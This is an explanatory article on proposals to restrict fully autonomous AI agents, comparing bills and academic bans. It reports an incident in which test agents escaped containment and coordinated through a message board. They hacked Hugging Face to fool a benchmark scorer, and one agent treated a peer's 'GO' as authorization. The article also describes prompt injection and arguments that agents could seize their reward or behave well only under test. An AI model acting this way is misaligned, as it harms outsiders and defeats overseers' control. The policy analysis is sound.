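# Proposals to Restrict or Prohibit Fully Autonomous AI Agents

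## What AI agents are and why some people want to limit them

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking a series of actions, such as running code, browsing the web or making a payment. While a chatbot asked about flights replies with advice, an agent can search the airlines' sites, fill in the forms and pay. Most general-purpose agents now on sale run on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.

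Some researchers and legislators want the law to restrict the most autonomous AI agents. They usually target fully autonomous agents, which act without a person who approves their steps or can limit them, although proposals define full autonomy differently. The word "agent" has no agreed definition either. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, treats being an agent as a matter of degree.

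### From model to agent

A language model on its own only produces text. To make an agent, a developer adds a scaffold, which is ordinary software that connects the model to tools and runs it in a loop. According to Toner and colleagues, the scaffold is usually a simple program. It writes the model's prompts, including instructions for using a browser or running code, and converts the model's output into commands that other software can execute.

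An agent works in a short loop. The model reads the goal and a record of what has happened so far, then proposes an action. The scaffold carries out the action and returns the result (a web page, an error message, a list of files) to the model as more text, and the model proposes the next action. This continues until the agent reaches the goal, gets stuck or reaches a limit that someone has set.

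In September 2026, OpenAI used a dinner order to demonstrate Dots, its personal agents. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes the demonstration, in which the loop runs roughly as follows. The user is working through dinner. The model proposes checking the calendar, and the scaffold fetches the evening's entries. The model then proposes a search for food delivery, and the scaffold returns restaurants and prices. The Dot offers the user two options. After the user picks one, the Dot pulls up the order details, and the loop stops until the user approves the order, which then goes in.

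That last pause matters for anyone drafting a rule because a developer can add it to the scaffold or remove it without changing the model. The same model can therefore be used in a closely supervised agent or a fully autonomous one.

The loop also explains why agents were poor for so long and then improved quickly. An agent can fail at any step, so even a low error rate matters in a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it completes a 100-step task without a mistake about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it does so about 90% of the time. In 2024, agents still made too many errors per step to complete long tasks reliably. When the organizers of the Georgetown workshop asked one to reserve a book at a library branch in Washington, it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch.

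### What agents do as of December 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by "time horizon", the length of software task that a model completes about half the time. Task length is the time a human expert would need. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The second estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the newer model.

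Agents can now complete longer tasks than they could then. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites reporting by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. Faisal adds that these models still fall short of people where the work calls for judgment and has no checkable answer. Day-long software tasks are therefore now routine for the best agents, though most employers would consider a 50% success rate far from reliable.

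Consumer agents do simpler tasks for many more people. OpenAI launched agents called Dots on September 29, 2026, and opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on December 2. A Dot can, among other things, browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on the accounts its user connects (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Each Dot has its own computer and browser in the cloud and keeps working when the user is away. In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI gives the example of a Dot that spots a price cut on a television its user bought a few weeks earlier, checks the store's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user agrees.

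OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes users setting goals for Dots, the company's AI agents, and defining what they can do on their own. OpenAI also sets some limits itself. Background research uses tools that can read but not change anything, and only the user can change a password, as Keverenge reports.

Payments have the strictest check. According to Pogorelec's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026), the user reviews the items, the total and the card before each purchase, then approves it with a face scan, a fingerprint or something similar. The card network then issues a substitute card number for the payment. Website logins are less strict. Once the user approves a login, the agent, called a Dot, stays signed in until the session expires, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you*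 (2026). Approving a login therefore covers whatever the agent does on that site during the session, while approving a payment covers only that payment.

OpenAI plans to change the payment check. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) quotes the company as expecting users to "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" over time, within limits such as a spending cap. By contrast, Amazon has blocked Muse, Meta's rival agent, from shopping on its site, and United Airlines has restricted agents' access to its digital platforms.

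### The reasons for limits

A chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until a person acts on it, but an agent has often already taken the wrong action by the time anyone checks. Toner and colleagues warn that the ability to pursue complex goals without human intervention could lead to more serious accidents. They add that an agent doesn't need a robot body to cause them, because it can order goods or hire people online. Some mistakes have a remedy. For example, a purchase through ChatGPT Wallet keeps the card's usual protection for eligible disputes. There is no such protection for emailing the wrong person or deleting the only copy of a file. Much of the debate about human approval concerns these "consequential actions", whose effects are serious or hard to reverse.

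Outsiders can also take control of an agent. The model reads its user's instructions and the contents of a web page as text, so an attacker can hide instructions in a page that the model may follow. Xcelcor reports that, according to OpenAI, the company's protections reduce this risk but do not remove it. The more access an agent has, the more harm an attacker can do. OpenAI says that the model never sees the password when it uses the password manager 1Password. This protects against password theft, but an attacker who takes control of a Dot that has already signed in can use the account without the password.

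When an agent causes harm, it may be hard to say who is responsible. One company may have trained the model and another built the scaffold, while a customer set the goal and a stranger planted the text that misdirected the agent. Toner and colleagues list agency, contract, criminal, tort, property and insurance law among the existing fields that will apply. They also list likely legal disputes, including what "state of mind" means for an agent and how industry standards should bear on negligence. The state-of-mind question is difficult because many offenses depend on what somebody knew or intended, and with an agent there may be no person who knew of or intended the act.

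The remaining worry is that an agent will pursue something nobody asked for. Developers train models partly by trial and error, rewarding them for completing tasks. Models sometimes learn to collect the reward without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. For years the standard example was a boat-racing game in which the AI player kept circling to hit the same targets and never finished the race. A much more serious case occurred in July 2026.

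### The July 2026 incident

On July 8, OpenAI began testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models try to write working attacks on software with known security flaws. The company deliberately ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its products have. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts how they got out of their test environment, exchanged messages through an improvised board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of this activity came from a research model that OpenAI had built for internal use only. The intrusion peaked between July 11 and July 13.

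OpenAI did not initially know that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert went off at OpenAI on July 19. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on July 20 and said so publicly on July 21. This chronology comes from *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

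Accounts of the scale differ. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that "thousands" of agents collaborated. The independent assessment by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, gives more precise figures, which should take precedence. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face. The assessment drew on over a thousand transcripts that OpenAI supplied and covered only July 7 to July 13.

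The agents caused some harm, but it was contained. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and gained credentials for the company's messaging platform. Some of them copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the agents had reached only a limited set of customer assets. The agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, though OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

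Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the benchmark's answers, METR and Redwood told Forlini. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make answers obtained by cheating look legitimate. The scorer OpenAI was using did not run the check they were trying to defeat, so the effort gained them nothing. Impossible tasks seem to have prompted much of this behavior. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and those 198 account for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board.

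In transcripts that OpenAI published, some agents recognized that attacking an outside company was probably beyond their task, and a few refused to take part. One agent stopped over this concern but continued when another agent posted "GO", which it took for authorization, although no human had given any. A rule that requires approval will therefore have to specify whose approval counts and how the agent's software verifies it.

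OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", but its account also contains the best evidence for a less alarming interpretation. In later tests, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases when they ran with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. The company also believes its current monitoring would have caught the agents more than a day before they breached Hugging Face. On this interpretation, the mistake was running powerful agents with the safeguards off, and the solution is to leave those safeguards on. That is reasonable, but OpenAI ran the tests itself, and its staff knew by then what to look for. Researchers cited by Axios doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

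### Three kinds of restriction, and the present default

Proposals to limit agents come in three main kinds. A ban would make it illegal to develop, release or use agents above some threshold of autonomy or capability. A licensing rule would allow such agents only after an authority has given permission. A human approval rule would leave agents legal but require a named person to approve each consequential action before the agent takes it. Human approval is narrower than human oversight, which is the general duty to monitor a system and be able to stop it.

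No general US federal statute currently bars fully autonomous agents, requires a license for them or requires a person to approve their actions, although members of Congress have introduced bills since the July incident. Developers may build these agents and deployers may use them, and ordinary contract, negligence and criminal law applies if something goes wrong. Much of the public record of the incident exists because OpenAI chose to publish its findings. Platformer, a technology newsletter, notes that nothing required the company to publish them in such detail.

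The federal government reviews some models before release. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on July 9 after a short preview period that gave the Trump administration time to review security concerns (Android Authority, *OpenAI launches an AI agent built to automate your entire job*, 2026). By then the ExploitGym tests had been running for a day. When OpenAI (2026) announced that it had deactivated the research model behind most of the attack, it confirmed that the model was never a candidate for release. A rule that takes effect only at release would therefore not have applied to it.

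## Barring the development of fully autonomous agents

A ban on development takes effect before release, so it could have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, depending on how the ban defined what it prohibited. Two groups of researchers and three members of Congress have proposed bans since 2024. An agent forbidden under one proposal may be legal under another, because they define the forbidden systems by different features: long-term planning, the freedom to write and run code, human-level ability, or self-improvement.

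### Long-term planning agents

The most carefully argued case for a ban is *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), by Cohen, Kolt, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. They would forbid developers to build any sufficiently capable "long-term planning agent", which they define as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan over another when it expects that plan to be "more conducive to a given goal over a long time horizon".

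This definition does not depend on whether humans approve what the system does. A system that only drafted ten-year strategies for a board of directors to vote on could meet it, while an agent that ran errands unsupervised all day might not, if each errand took a few minutes.

The central example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which means it learns by trial and error with rewards. Because people control the reward, they can withhold it. Cohen and colleagues say this gives an advanced system a strong incentive "to take humans out of the loop" if it has the opportunity. An agent that seized control of its own reward could set it to the maximum and keep it there. In a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, a US policy group, Michael Cohen said that such an agent would still face some chance of a person interrupting it, and could always lower that chance by using more energy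 on its defenses. Cohen thinks human extinction would be a likely side effect.

An agent's incentive to seize control of its reward depends on how far ahead it counts, how likely it is to succeed and how much it would gain. Suppose an agent gets 0.8 points per step, out of a possible 1, for doing its job. Seizing control would take 100 steps, during which it would get nothing, and would then bring it the full point at every step. If the attempt fails, people shut the agent off. An agent that counts only the next 50 steps has no reason to try. One that counts the next 1,000 steps would do better on average by trying if its chance of success is above 89%, since it is comparing a chance at 900 points with a certain 800. Over a million steps, the break-even chance falls to 80%, or to about 30% if doing its job brought only 0.3 points per step.

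Cohen has designed an agent that relies on the same arithmetic. It works in a sealed room with one person and counts only the reward it receives before the door opens. It may understand the outside world very well, but it gains nothing by changing it. Cohen believes developers could build this agent, but concedes that it would be inconvenient for some uses because it could not interact with the economy at high speed.

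The incentive does not arise for every agent. Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne set out the necessary conditions in an earlier paper, which Cohen summarized for the Center for AI Policy:

- The agent forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do.
- It gathers information whenever the information is worth more than it costs.
- It does not rule out in advance that tampering with the channel that delivers its reward would bring high reward.
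- Experimenting with that channel is not extremely costly.
- Some course of action exists by which it could expect to take over.

The *Science* article's distinctive claim is that testing before sale, the usual response to a dangerous product, will not work for sufficiently capable planners because it is unlikely to uncover their dangerous tendencies. If testers give an agent a real opportunity to escape human control, it may succeed. If they give it a fake one, such as a simulated network, a capable agent may recognize the simulation, and its best strategy is then to behave well so that it passes the test and is released. Tricking agents this way could work for years. Cohen imagines hundreds of papers showing that it works on the most advanced agents of the day, and says that all of them would be irrelevant to the first agent that could recognize a test.

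Cohen and colleagues conclude that nobody should build long-term planners, because some could escape human control and no valid test can show that a given one would not. They do not regard the ban as permanent. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that some of these planners would in theory be "not only benign but magnificent", and that legislators should relax the ban once scientists can identify them.

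To make the ban work, the proposal includes strict controls on the resources developers need to build such agents, along with mandatory reporting. Lawmakers would write the definition into statute and choose proxies for capability. They need proxies because an agent that can hide its intentions during a test may also be able to hide its abilities. Computing power is an obvious candidate because a regulator can count it before training begins, but it is a rough guide. Even direct measurements of ability, such as METR's time horizons, are very uncertain.

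A numerical threshold fixed in statute could also be wrong within a few years, even if the agents stayed the same. Cohen wants to prevent agents from escaping human control, and he points out that how much intelligence an agent needs to escape depends on the world it is in. Better computer security would raise that level, and connecting agents to more banks and power stations would lower it.

### How well the argument holds up

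A serious objection to the claim about reward is that training a system with reward does not guarantee that the finished system will pursue reward. It may only acquire habits that earned reward in training, and a habit of writing good code gives it no reason to seize control of the grading. People also learn partly from reward, and Cohen acknowledges that many of them would refuse a machine that fed them whatever experiences they liked. He says nobody understands the brain well enough to explain the difference. He responds that an agent that explores widely for whatever brings reward will perform better in a complicated world, so the most capable agents are likely to do this. In the same interview, he described the language models of 2024 as weak reinforcement learners that owed their strength to imitating human text. The argument applies better to agents that gain more of their ability from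 trial and error.

The July 2026 incident is some evidence for Cohen's side, because breaking into a company to learn how to fool a scorer is quite close to tampering with the source of reward. It is still far from trying to remove human control permanently.

The incident is evidence both for and against relying on tests. The agents misbehaved during a test, which means that tests can still reveal dangerous tendencies in current models. But OpenAI's agents also got out of the test environment and harmed an outsider, as one would expect from the dilemma when an agent has a real opportunity. Cohen would presumably discount the models' better behavior in OpenAI's later tests, since an agent that recognized the test would have behaved well too. He may be right, but on this reasoning no series of good test results could ever count against the ban, and a legislator should know that before accepting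 this reasoning.

Even if behavioral tests fail, developers might find other evidence of safety. They could examine a model's internal workings, or use a design like Cohen's sealed room, where safety does not depend on the agent's good conduct. Some researchers hope to have weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. Cohen rejects this for reinforcement learners because an agent that took control could give all its supervisors the maximum reward, leaving them no reason to side with humans. Collusion between AI systems has already occurred, although the agents that cooperated in July were peers rather than supervisors.

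The last step, from "nobody can show it is safe" to "nobody should build it", requires weighing the risk against what a ban would give up. Cohen accepts that a ban would prohibit some harmless systems. That loss looks small if the alternative is a real chance of extinction, but someone who thinks the chance is one in a million will see it differently. This step also depends on a ban actually preventing the systems from being built. If developers abroad continued, a national ban might only change who built the first one.

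For someone drafting a statute, the more immediate problem is the word "designed". Suppose a developer trains a model only to judge how good a plan is. A second developer, who has trained no model, writes a scaffold that asks the model for twenty plans, has it score them and carries out the best. The combined system chooses plans by how well they serve a goal, even though the first developer never designed a planner. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks* makes the same point with chess, arguing that a program that classifies moves by quality becomes a chess-playing agent as soon as somebody labels its outputs as moves. The commenter is criticizing the non-agentic "Scientist AI" that *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) offers as an alternative to agents, but the example raises the same problem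 for a ban on planners. A workable rule would have to cover whoever assembles the system as well as whoever trains the model. It would also have to specify how long "long" is, because the definition does not settle whether a week-long task is long enough.

### Five levels of autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion based on more ordinary harms. All four authors worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked the following year. They define an AI agent as software that can create "context-specific plans in non-deterministic environments", meaning that it works out what to do in situations its developers did not script. They sort systems that use AI models into five levels by how much the model controls.

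| Level | What the model does | Who is in control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Produces output that has no effect on how the program runs | Human |
| Router | Chooses which of several paths the program takes | Human decides how functions work, system decides when they run |
| Tool call | Chooses a tool and the inputs to give it | Human decides what functions do, system decides how they run |
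| Multi-step agent | Decides whether to continue and what to do next | Human decides which functions exist, system decides which to use, when and how |
| Fully autonomous agent | Writes new code and runs it | System |

Mitchell and colleagues would prohibit only the highest level of autonomy. They prefer "semi-autonomous" systems, over which people keep some control, and call for reliable ways to override them.

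They claim that the more control a user gives up, the greater the risk to people. To support this, they collected descriptions of agents from research papers, product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news articles, and identified 14 values that agents might help or harm, such as privacy, accuracy and efficiency. They then considered how increasing autonomy affects each value. By their count, it makes the risks worse for nine of the 14, including safety, security, privacy and truthfulness. For the other five (assistiveness, efficiency, equity, relevance and sustainability), it brings both benefits and risks.

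Some of the reasoning behind these ratings is persuasive. When a multi-step agent gets an answer wrong, it bases its next step on the error, which a simple processor does not do. Guardrails cover the situations people anticipated when writing them, but an autonomous agent can keep creating new processes outside them. An agent that operates a computer through the same screens as a person can delete files or spend money without setting off any alarm.

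But the ratings are the authors' own judgments. They ran no experiment and counted no accidents, and an upward arrow does not show how steeply a risk climbs. A steady rise in risk also does not explain why a ban should begin at the fifth level instead of the fourth, but Mitchell and colleagues answer this in their discussion of security. At the first four levels, developers control the code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from communicating with third parties. An agent that writes and runs new code can create breaches its developers did not foresee, a description that fits the July agents well.

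The threshold for the fifth level is less clear, because the October 2025 revision of the paper defines it in two ways. The introduction defines fully autonomous agents as systems "capable of writing and executing their own code beyond predefined constraints". The table of levels omits the reference to constraints and describes a model that "creates & executes new code".

A ban using the table's wording would outlaw coding agents, because their purpose is to write and run code. The introduction's wording would forbid only agents that could get past their limits, so a coding agent that stays inside a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) would be legal.

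The narrower wording is the better basis for a law, but it is hard to apply because whether an agent can exceed its constraints depends on the strength of the sandbox as well as the agent. OpenAI did not know that its models could break the constraints on the July tests until they did. A developer who wants to know beforehand whether an agent is legal would have to test whether it can escape, which raises Cohen's dilemma again.

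Whether an agent writes new code is also an imperfect measure of how much control people have over it. A programmer who reads and approves every command before a coding agent runs it is in control, even though the agent is writing new code. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent with access to a bank account could drain it. The agent could do this by misusing a payment tool, without writing any new code, so it would count as a multi-step agent and the ban would not cover it. They noted that companies had held back from releasing agents that could buy things autonomously, but OpenAI now plans to loosen that restraint.

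Mitchell and colleagues consider some objections. Supporters of full autonomy have argued that it would help scientists understand human intelligence, that strong AI could offset human error and irrationality, and that artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human abilities in every area) would by nature be fully autonomous. If that last claim is right, banning full autonomy means giving up a technology that might help with climate change and hunger. The authors reply that people should keep some control over general intelligence too, if anyone builds it. This answers people who want general intelligence and don't care whether it is fully autonomous, but not those who think it has to be.

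They find "no clear benefit" in fully autonomous agents. This is hard to reconcile with their own ratings, in which more autonomy can bring more assistance, greater efficiency and more relevant results. They may mean that going from the fourth level to the fifth adds no worthwhile benefit, but coding agents are the obvious counterexample, at least under the broader definition.

The paper closes with the example of a nuclear false alarm in 1980, when computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. This is a good argument for having a person check before anyone launches a missile, but nobody proposed banning the warning computers. A human decision between the warning and the response prevented disaster, and a legislator could require such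 a decision for AI agents without banning their development.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026. Sanders cited the Hugging Face attack, as Axios reports in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

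Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence in two ways. A system counts if its abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes overthrowing or undermining the US government.

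The summary's word "match" sets a low bar. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for AI well beyond human ability, and an AI that only matched people would be artificial general intelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), which covers the bill's unveiling on September 23, describes AI that "exceeds" human cognition, and the choice of verb could decide the outcome if a company is prosecuted. The summary also doesn't specify which people the AI must match. Matching an average adult across many tasks is far easier than matching the best expert in each.

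The phrase about easy modification would close a gap in Cohen and colleagues' definition by covering developers who release a powerful model without a scaffold and leave customers to turn it into an agent. It would also create difficulties for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter.

The bill also bans systems that fall short of superintelligence but have a "superintelligence precursor characteristic." Del Schlangen explains in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that the bill defines this as a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another concerns bypassing restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call mentions three more: the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons,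 to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed even one of these traits. Because the ban would include systems used only by a company's own staff, it would cover systems like OpenAI's July research model. Read literally, the word "possess" would extend the ban further, to a university or a hobbyist with a downloaded copy of such a model.

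An individual who violates the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means dissolution. According to Reason, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a substantial risk, so a developer who suspected that a model might display a listed trait and trained it anyway could be liable without having wanted that result.

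Schlangen's main objection is that the bill would outlaw AI that people already use. The best evidence for this comes from the sponsors, who wrote in their press release that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI", which are two of the listed traits. Schlangen also cites a METR estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, with AI's own contribution to research accounting for most of the acceleration. It is debatable whether doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill's wording is "automate or greatly accelerate", so it would cover a system that automates research even if the acceleration were modest.

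Current systems seem to have the other traits too. Language models can deceive people, and a coding agent that can edit files can edit its own scaffold, which arguably modifies its functions. A court might read "displays" narrowly and require a system to have done these things. Even that reading could cover the July agents, which had hacked into another company.

The closest thing to a reply came from Casar, before the objection appeared. When the sponsors unveiled the bill, he said it would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs, Roll Call reports. His claim about the bill is true but does not answer the objection, because a law could allow a program that reads X-rays and still outlaw every leading general-purpose model.

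The sponsors' summary contains a better defense. In it, the new federal agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands or conducting unauthorized cyberattacks, and would supervise destruction only for superintelligence itself. On that reading, a present-day model with a forbidden trait could stay in use once its developer removed the trait. But developers may be unable to remove some traits without also removing useful abilities, since finding a security flaw to attack it takes largely the same skill as finding it to fix it.

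The sponsors may also intend the bill to affect current models, since they want a pause now and cite what current models do as the reason. In that case, Schlangen has described the policy correctly, and the disagreement is over whether it is a good one. The bill's title would still mislead, because most readers would not expect a ban on superintelligence to cover software they already use.

In November, Casar spoke of a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. When asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the existing bill, which gives drafters little guidance. Reason found that it uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" once, without defining it.

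### Khanna's bill on self-improving AI

Representative Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would ban models that recursively improve themselves. It would also ban models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. Both bans would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. The agency would also license the training and deployment of frontier models. These details come from a summary Khanna gave to CNBC, which Stan (2026) recounts in *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports*.

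The part about objectives and controls is the closest either bill comes to banning autonomy itself. It concerns agents that change, without a person's involvement, the means by which people control them. A highly capable agent could remain legal if it did not alter its shutdown controls. This restriction is much narrower than the Sanders–Casar list and easier to defend, because very few legitimate products need to rewrite their own shutdown controls.

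Recursive self-improvement is harder to define. If it means a model that retrains itself with no human involvement, the ban might affect little that companies do today. If it means AI that helps researchers build the next model, the leading companies may already be doing it. A statute would have to specify how much of the work people must still do, and at which stages.

Khanna would also make it a crime for employees to disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems, or to knowingly deploy an unauthorized system. This would make identifiable people responsible, which a rule aimed at "the model" cannot do. Depending on the final wording, it could also criminalize safety work, because testers often have to switch off some safeguards to learn what a model can do, as OpenAI did in July. An exception for authorized testing would solve this, and the agency could require stronger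 containment in return.

### The same agents under each definition

None of the four proposals bans exactly what the phrase "fully autonomous agent" suggests. Applying them to the three systems below shows how they differ. The first is a shopping agent that runs on a leading general-purpose model, uses ready-made tools and asks its user before every payment. The second is a coding agent that works in a sandbox for a week without asking anyone. The third is OpenAI's research model from July.

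| Proposal | Shopping agent | Coding agent | July research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Probably legal, as its tasks are short | Depends on what counts as "long" and on the capability threshold | Perhaps banned; its escape is evidence of capability |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Legal | Banned under the table's wording; legal under the introduction's if it cannot get past its limits | Banned |
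| Sanders–Casar | Banned if the underlying model shows a listed trait | Banned if the underlying model shows a listed trait | Banned, as it hacked into other computers |
| Khanna | Legal | Legal unless it improves itself or changes its own controls | Unclear; it escaped containment, but that may differ from changing its containment controls |

The Sanders–Casar bill could ban the shopping agent, even though that agent is the most closely supervised of the three. The bill's restrictions depend on what the model can do, so adding an approval step to the scaffold would not exempt it. By contrast, a weak model with unsupervised access to a company's payroll would probably be legal under every one of these proposals, even though it might do a great deal of damage.

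## Defining which agents a rule covers

None of the four proposals covers the weak model with access to a payroll, because none of them depends on what an agent can access. A rule's other provisions, such as who needs a license or whose approval counts, apply only to the systems its definition covers. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) warn that a framework without gradations may apply identical standards to very different agents, "creating either unnecessary barriers or dangerous oversight gaps."

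A rule can cover agents without defining them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act deliberately leaves the word undefined. The Act still covers agents because its definition of an AI system includes machines that operate with "varying levels of autonomy". This works for a law about AI in general, but a ban or license specifically for agents needs a definition that excludes other AI systems, such as spam filters.

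Drafters can define which agents a rule covers by the computing power used to train the model, the system's capabilities, how long it acts without human involvement, what it has permission to access, or what role its user keeps.

### Computing power and ability

The AI Act already uses training compute as a threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are basic steps of arithmetic. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one) of training text. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOPs, above the threshold.

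In *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, IBM researcher Osogami (2025) accepts that training compute predicts the abilities of ordinary language models fairly well, but considers it inadequate for agents because they gain much of their reasoning ability after training, by computing for longer when someone uses them. An agent that searches through thousands of possible plans may be far more capable than another agent running on the same model.

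Limiting compute at the time of use would not solve this. The benefit of extra compute varies with the model and the task. An agent can store the results of one run and use them in the next, so it is unclear where a run ends. Several people may run the same agent in parallel without knowing about each other. An agent that keeps learning can also train itself to do in one step what previously took a long search.

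A test of ability tracks the danger more closely, but a capable agent may hide what it can do. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) instead proposes applying simple classifiers to a model's internal activity to measure how rigid its preferences are, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues a goal. Developers could turn down each trait with a "slider", and regulators could set a maximum. These measurements would be harder for a model to fake than good behavior, but the paper acknowledges that the approach still needs validation. The scaffold, which is the software that runs the model, could also restore what a slider removes, for example by making the agent persistent through restarting the model every time it gives up.

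### Limiting how long an agent acts alone

Osogami would regulate agents by the length of the action sequences they carry out without human involvement. Developers choose which actions an agent can take, so they can exclude any that are dangerous individually, such as launching a weapon. The remaining danger comes from combinations of actions. Judging a combination properly would require knowing the state of the agent's environment, which nobody can fully observe. The proposal therefore relies on the agent's own actions, which are easy to record.

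The limit on the number of actions would rise gradually. Once there is enough evidence that all sequences of up to, say, 99 actions carry very low existential risk, the regulator would treat sequences of 100 as low-risk and allow them. After 100 actions, the agent would have to finish, shut down or continue under a person's careful supervision. Developers or deployers would submit a list of permitted actions, the proposed limit and the safety evidence. They could count only actions with effects outside the agent, such as calls to other software, and ignore its internal reasoning. Osogami intends the process to slow the growth of autonomy.

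The weak point is the evidence, because a million runs without a catastrophe show with 95% confidence only that the chance per run is below about three in a million. An agent that made a million runs a day could stay within that bound and still cause about three catastrophes a day. Osogami also notes that an agent might behave harmlessly until a particular date, in which case a good record with short sequences is no evidence that longer ones are safe.

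Limiting how long an agent may run, instead of its actions, would be simpler but worse. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long its coding agent, Claude Code, worked before stopping. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, while the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic calls duration an imperfect measure, since a model that is faster or divides the work among helper agents finishes the same work sooner without being any less autonomous. METR's time horizons would be no substitute, because they measure ability rather than autonomy.

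### The role the user keeps

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to act without its user. They distinguish five levels, illustrated here by an agent that helps with a research report.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator: plans and directs the work | Suggests searches and summarizes pages on request |
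| 2 | Collaborator: shares the work and can take over at any time | Drafts a plan for the user to edit, then does its share |
| 3 | Consultant: gives feedback and can pause the agent, but may be unable to take over | Leads the work and asks which topics to explore |
| 4 | Approver: responds when the agent is blocked or needs a consequential action signed off | Asks for a login, or for a yes or no on the report's format |
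| 5 | Observer: can read the logs and use an emergency off switch | Delivers the finished report without asking anything |

Their main argument is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from ability. A very capable agent has a low level of autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a simple agent that runs unattended can have a high one. The scale is useful to legislators because developers can comply with a rule based on it by changing the product, without making the model less capable.

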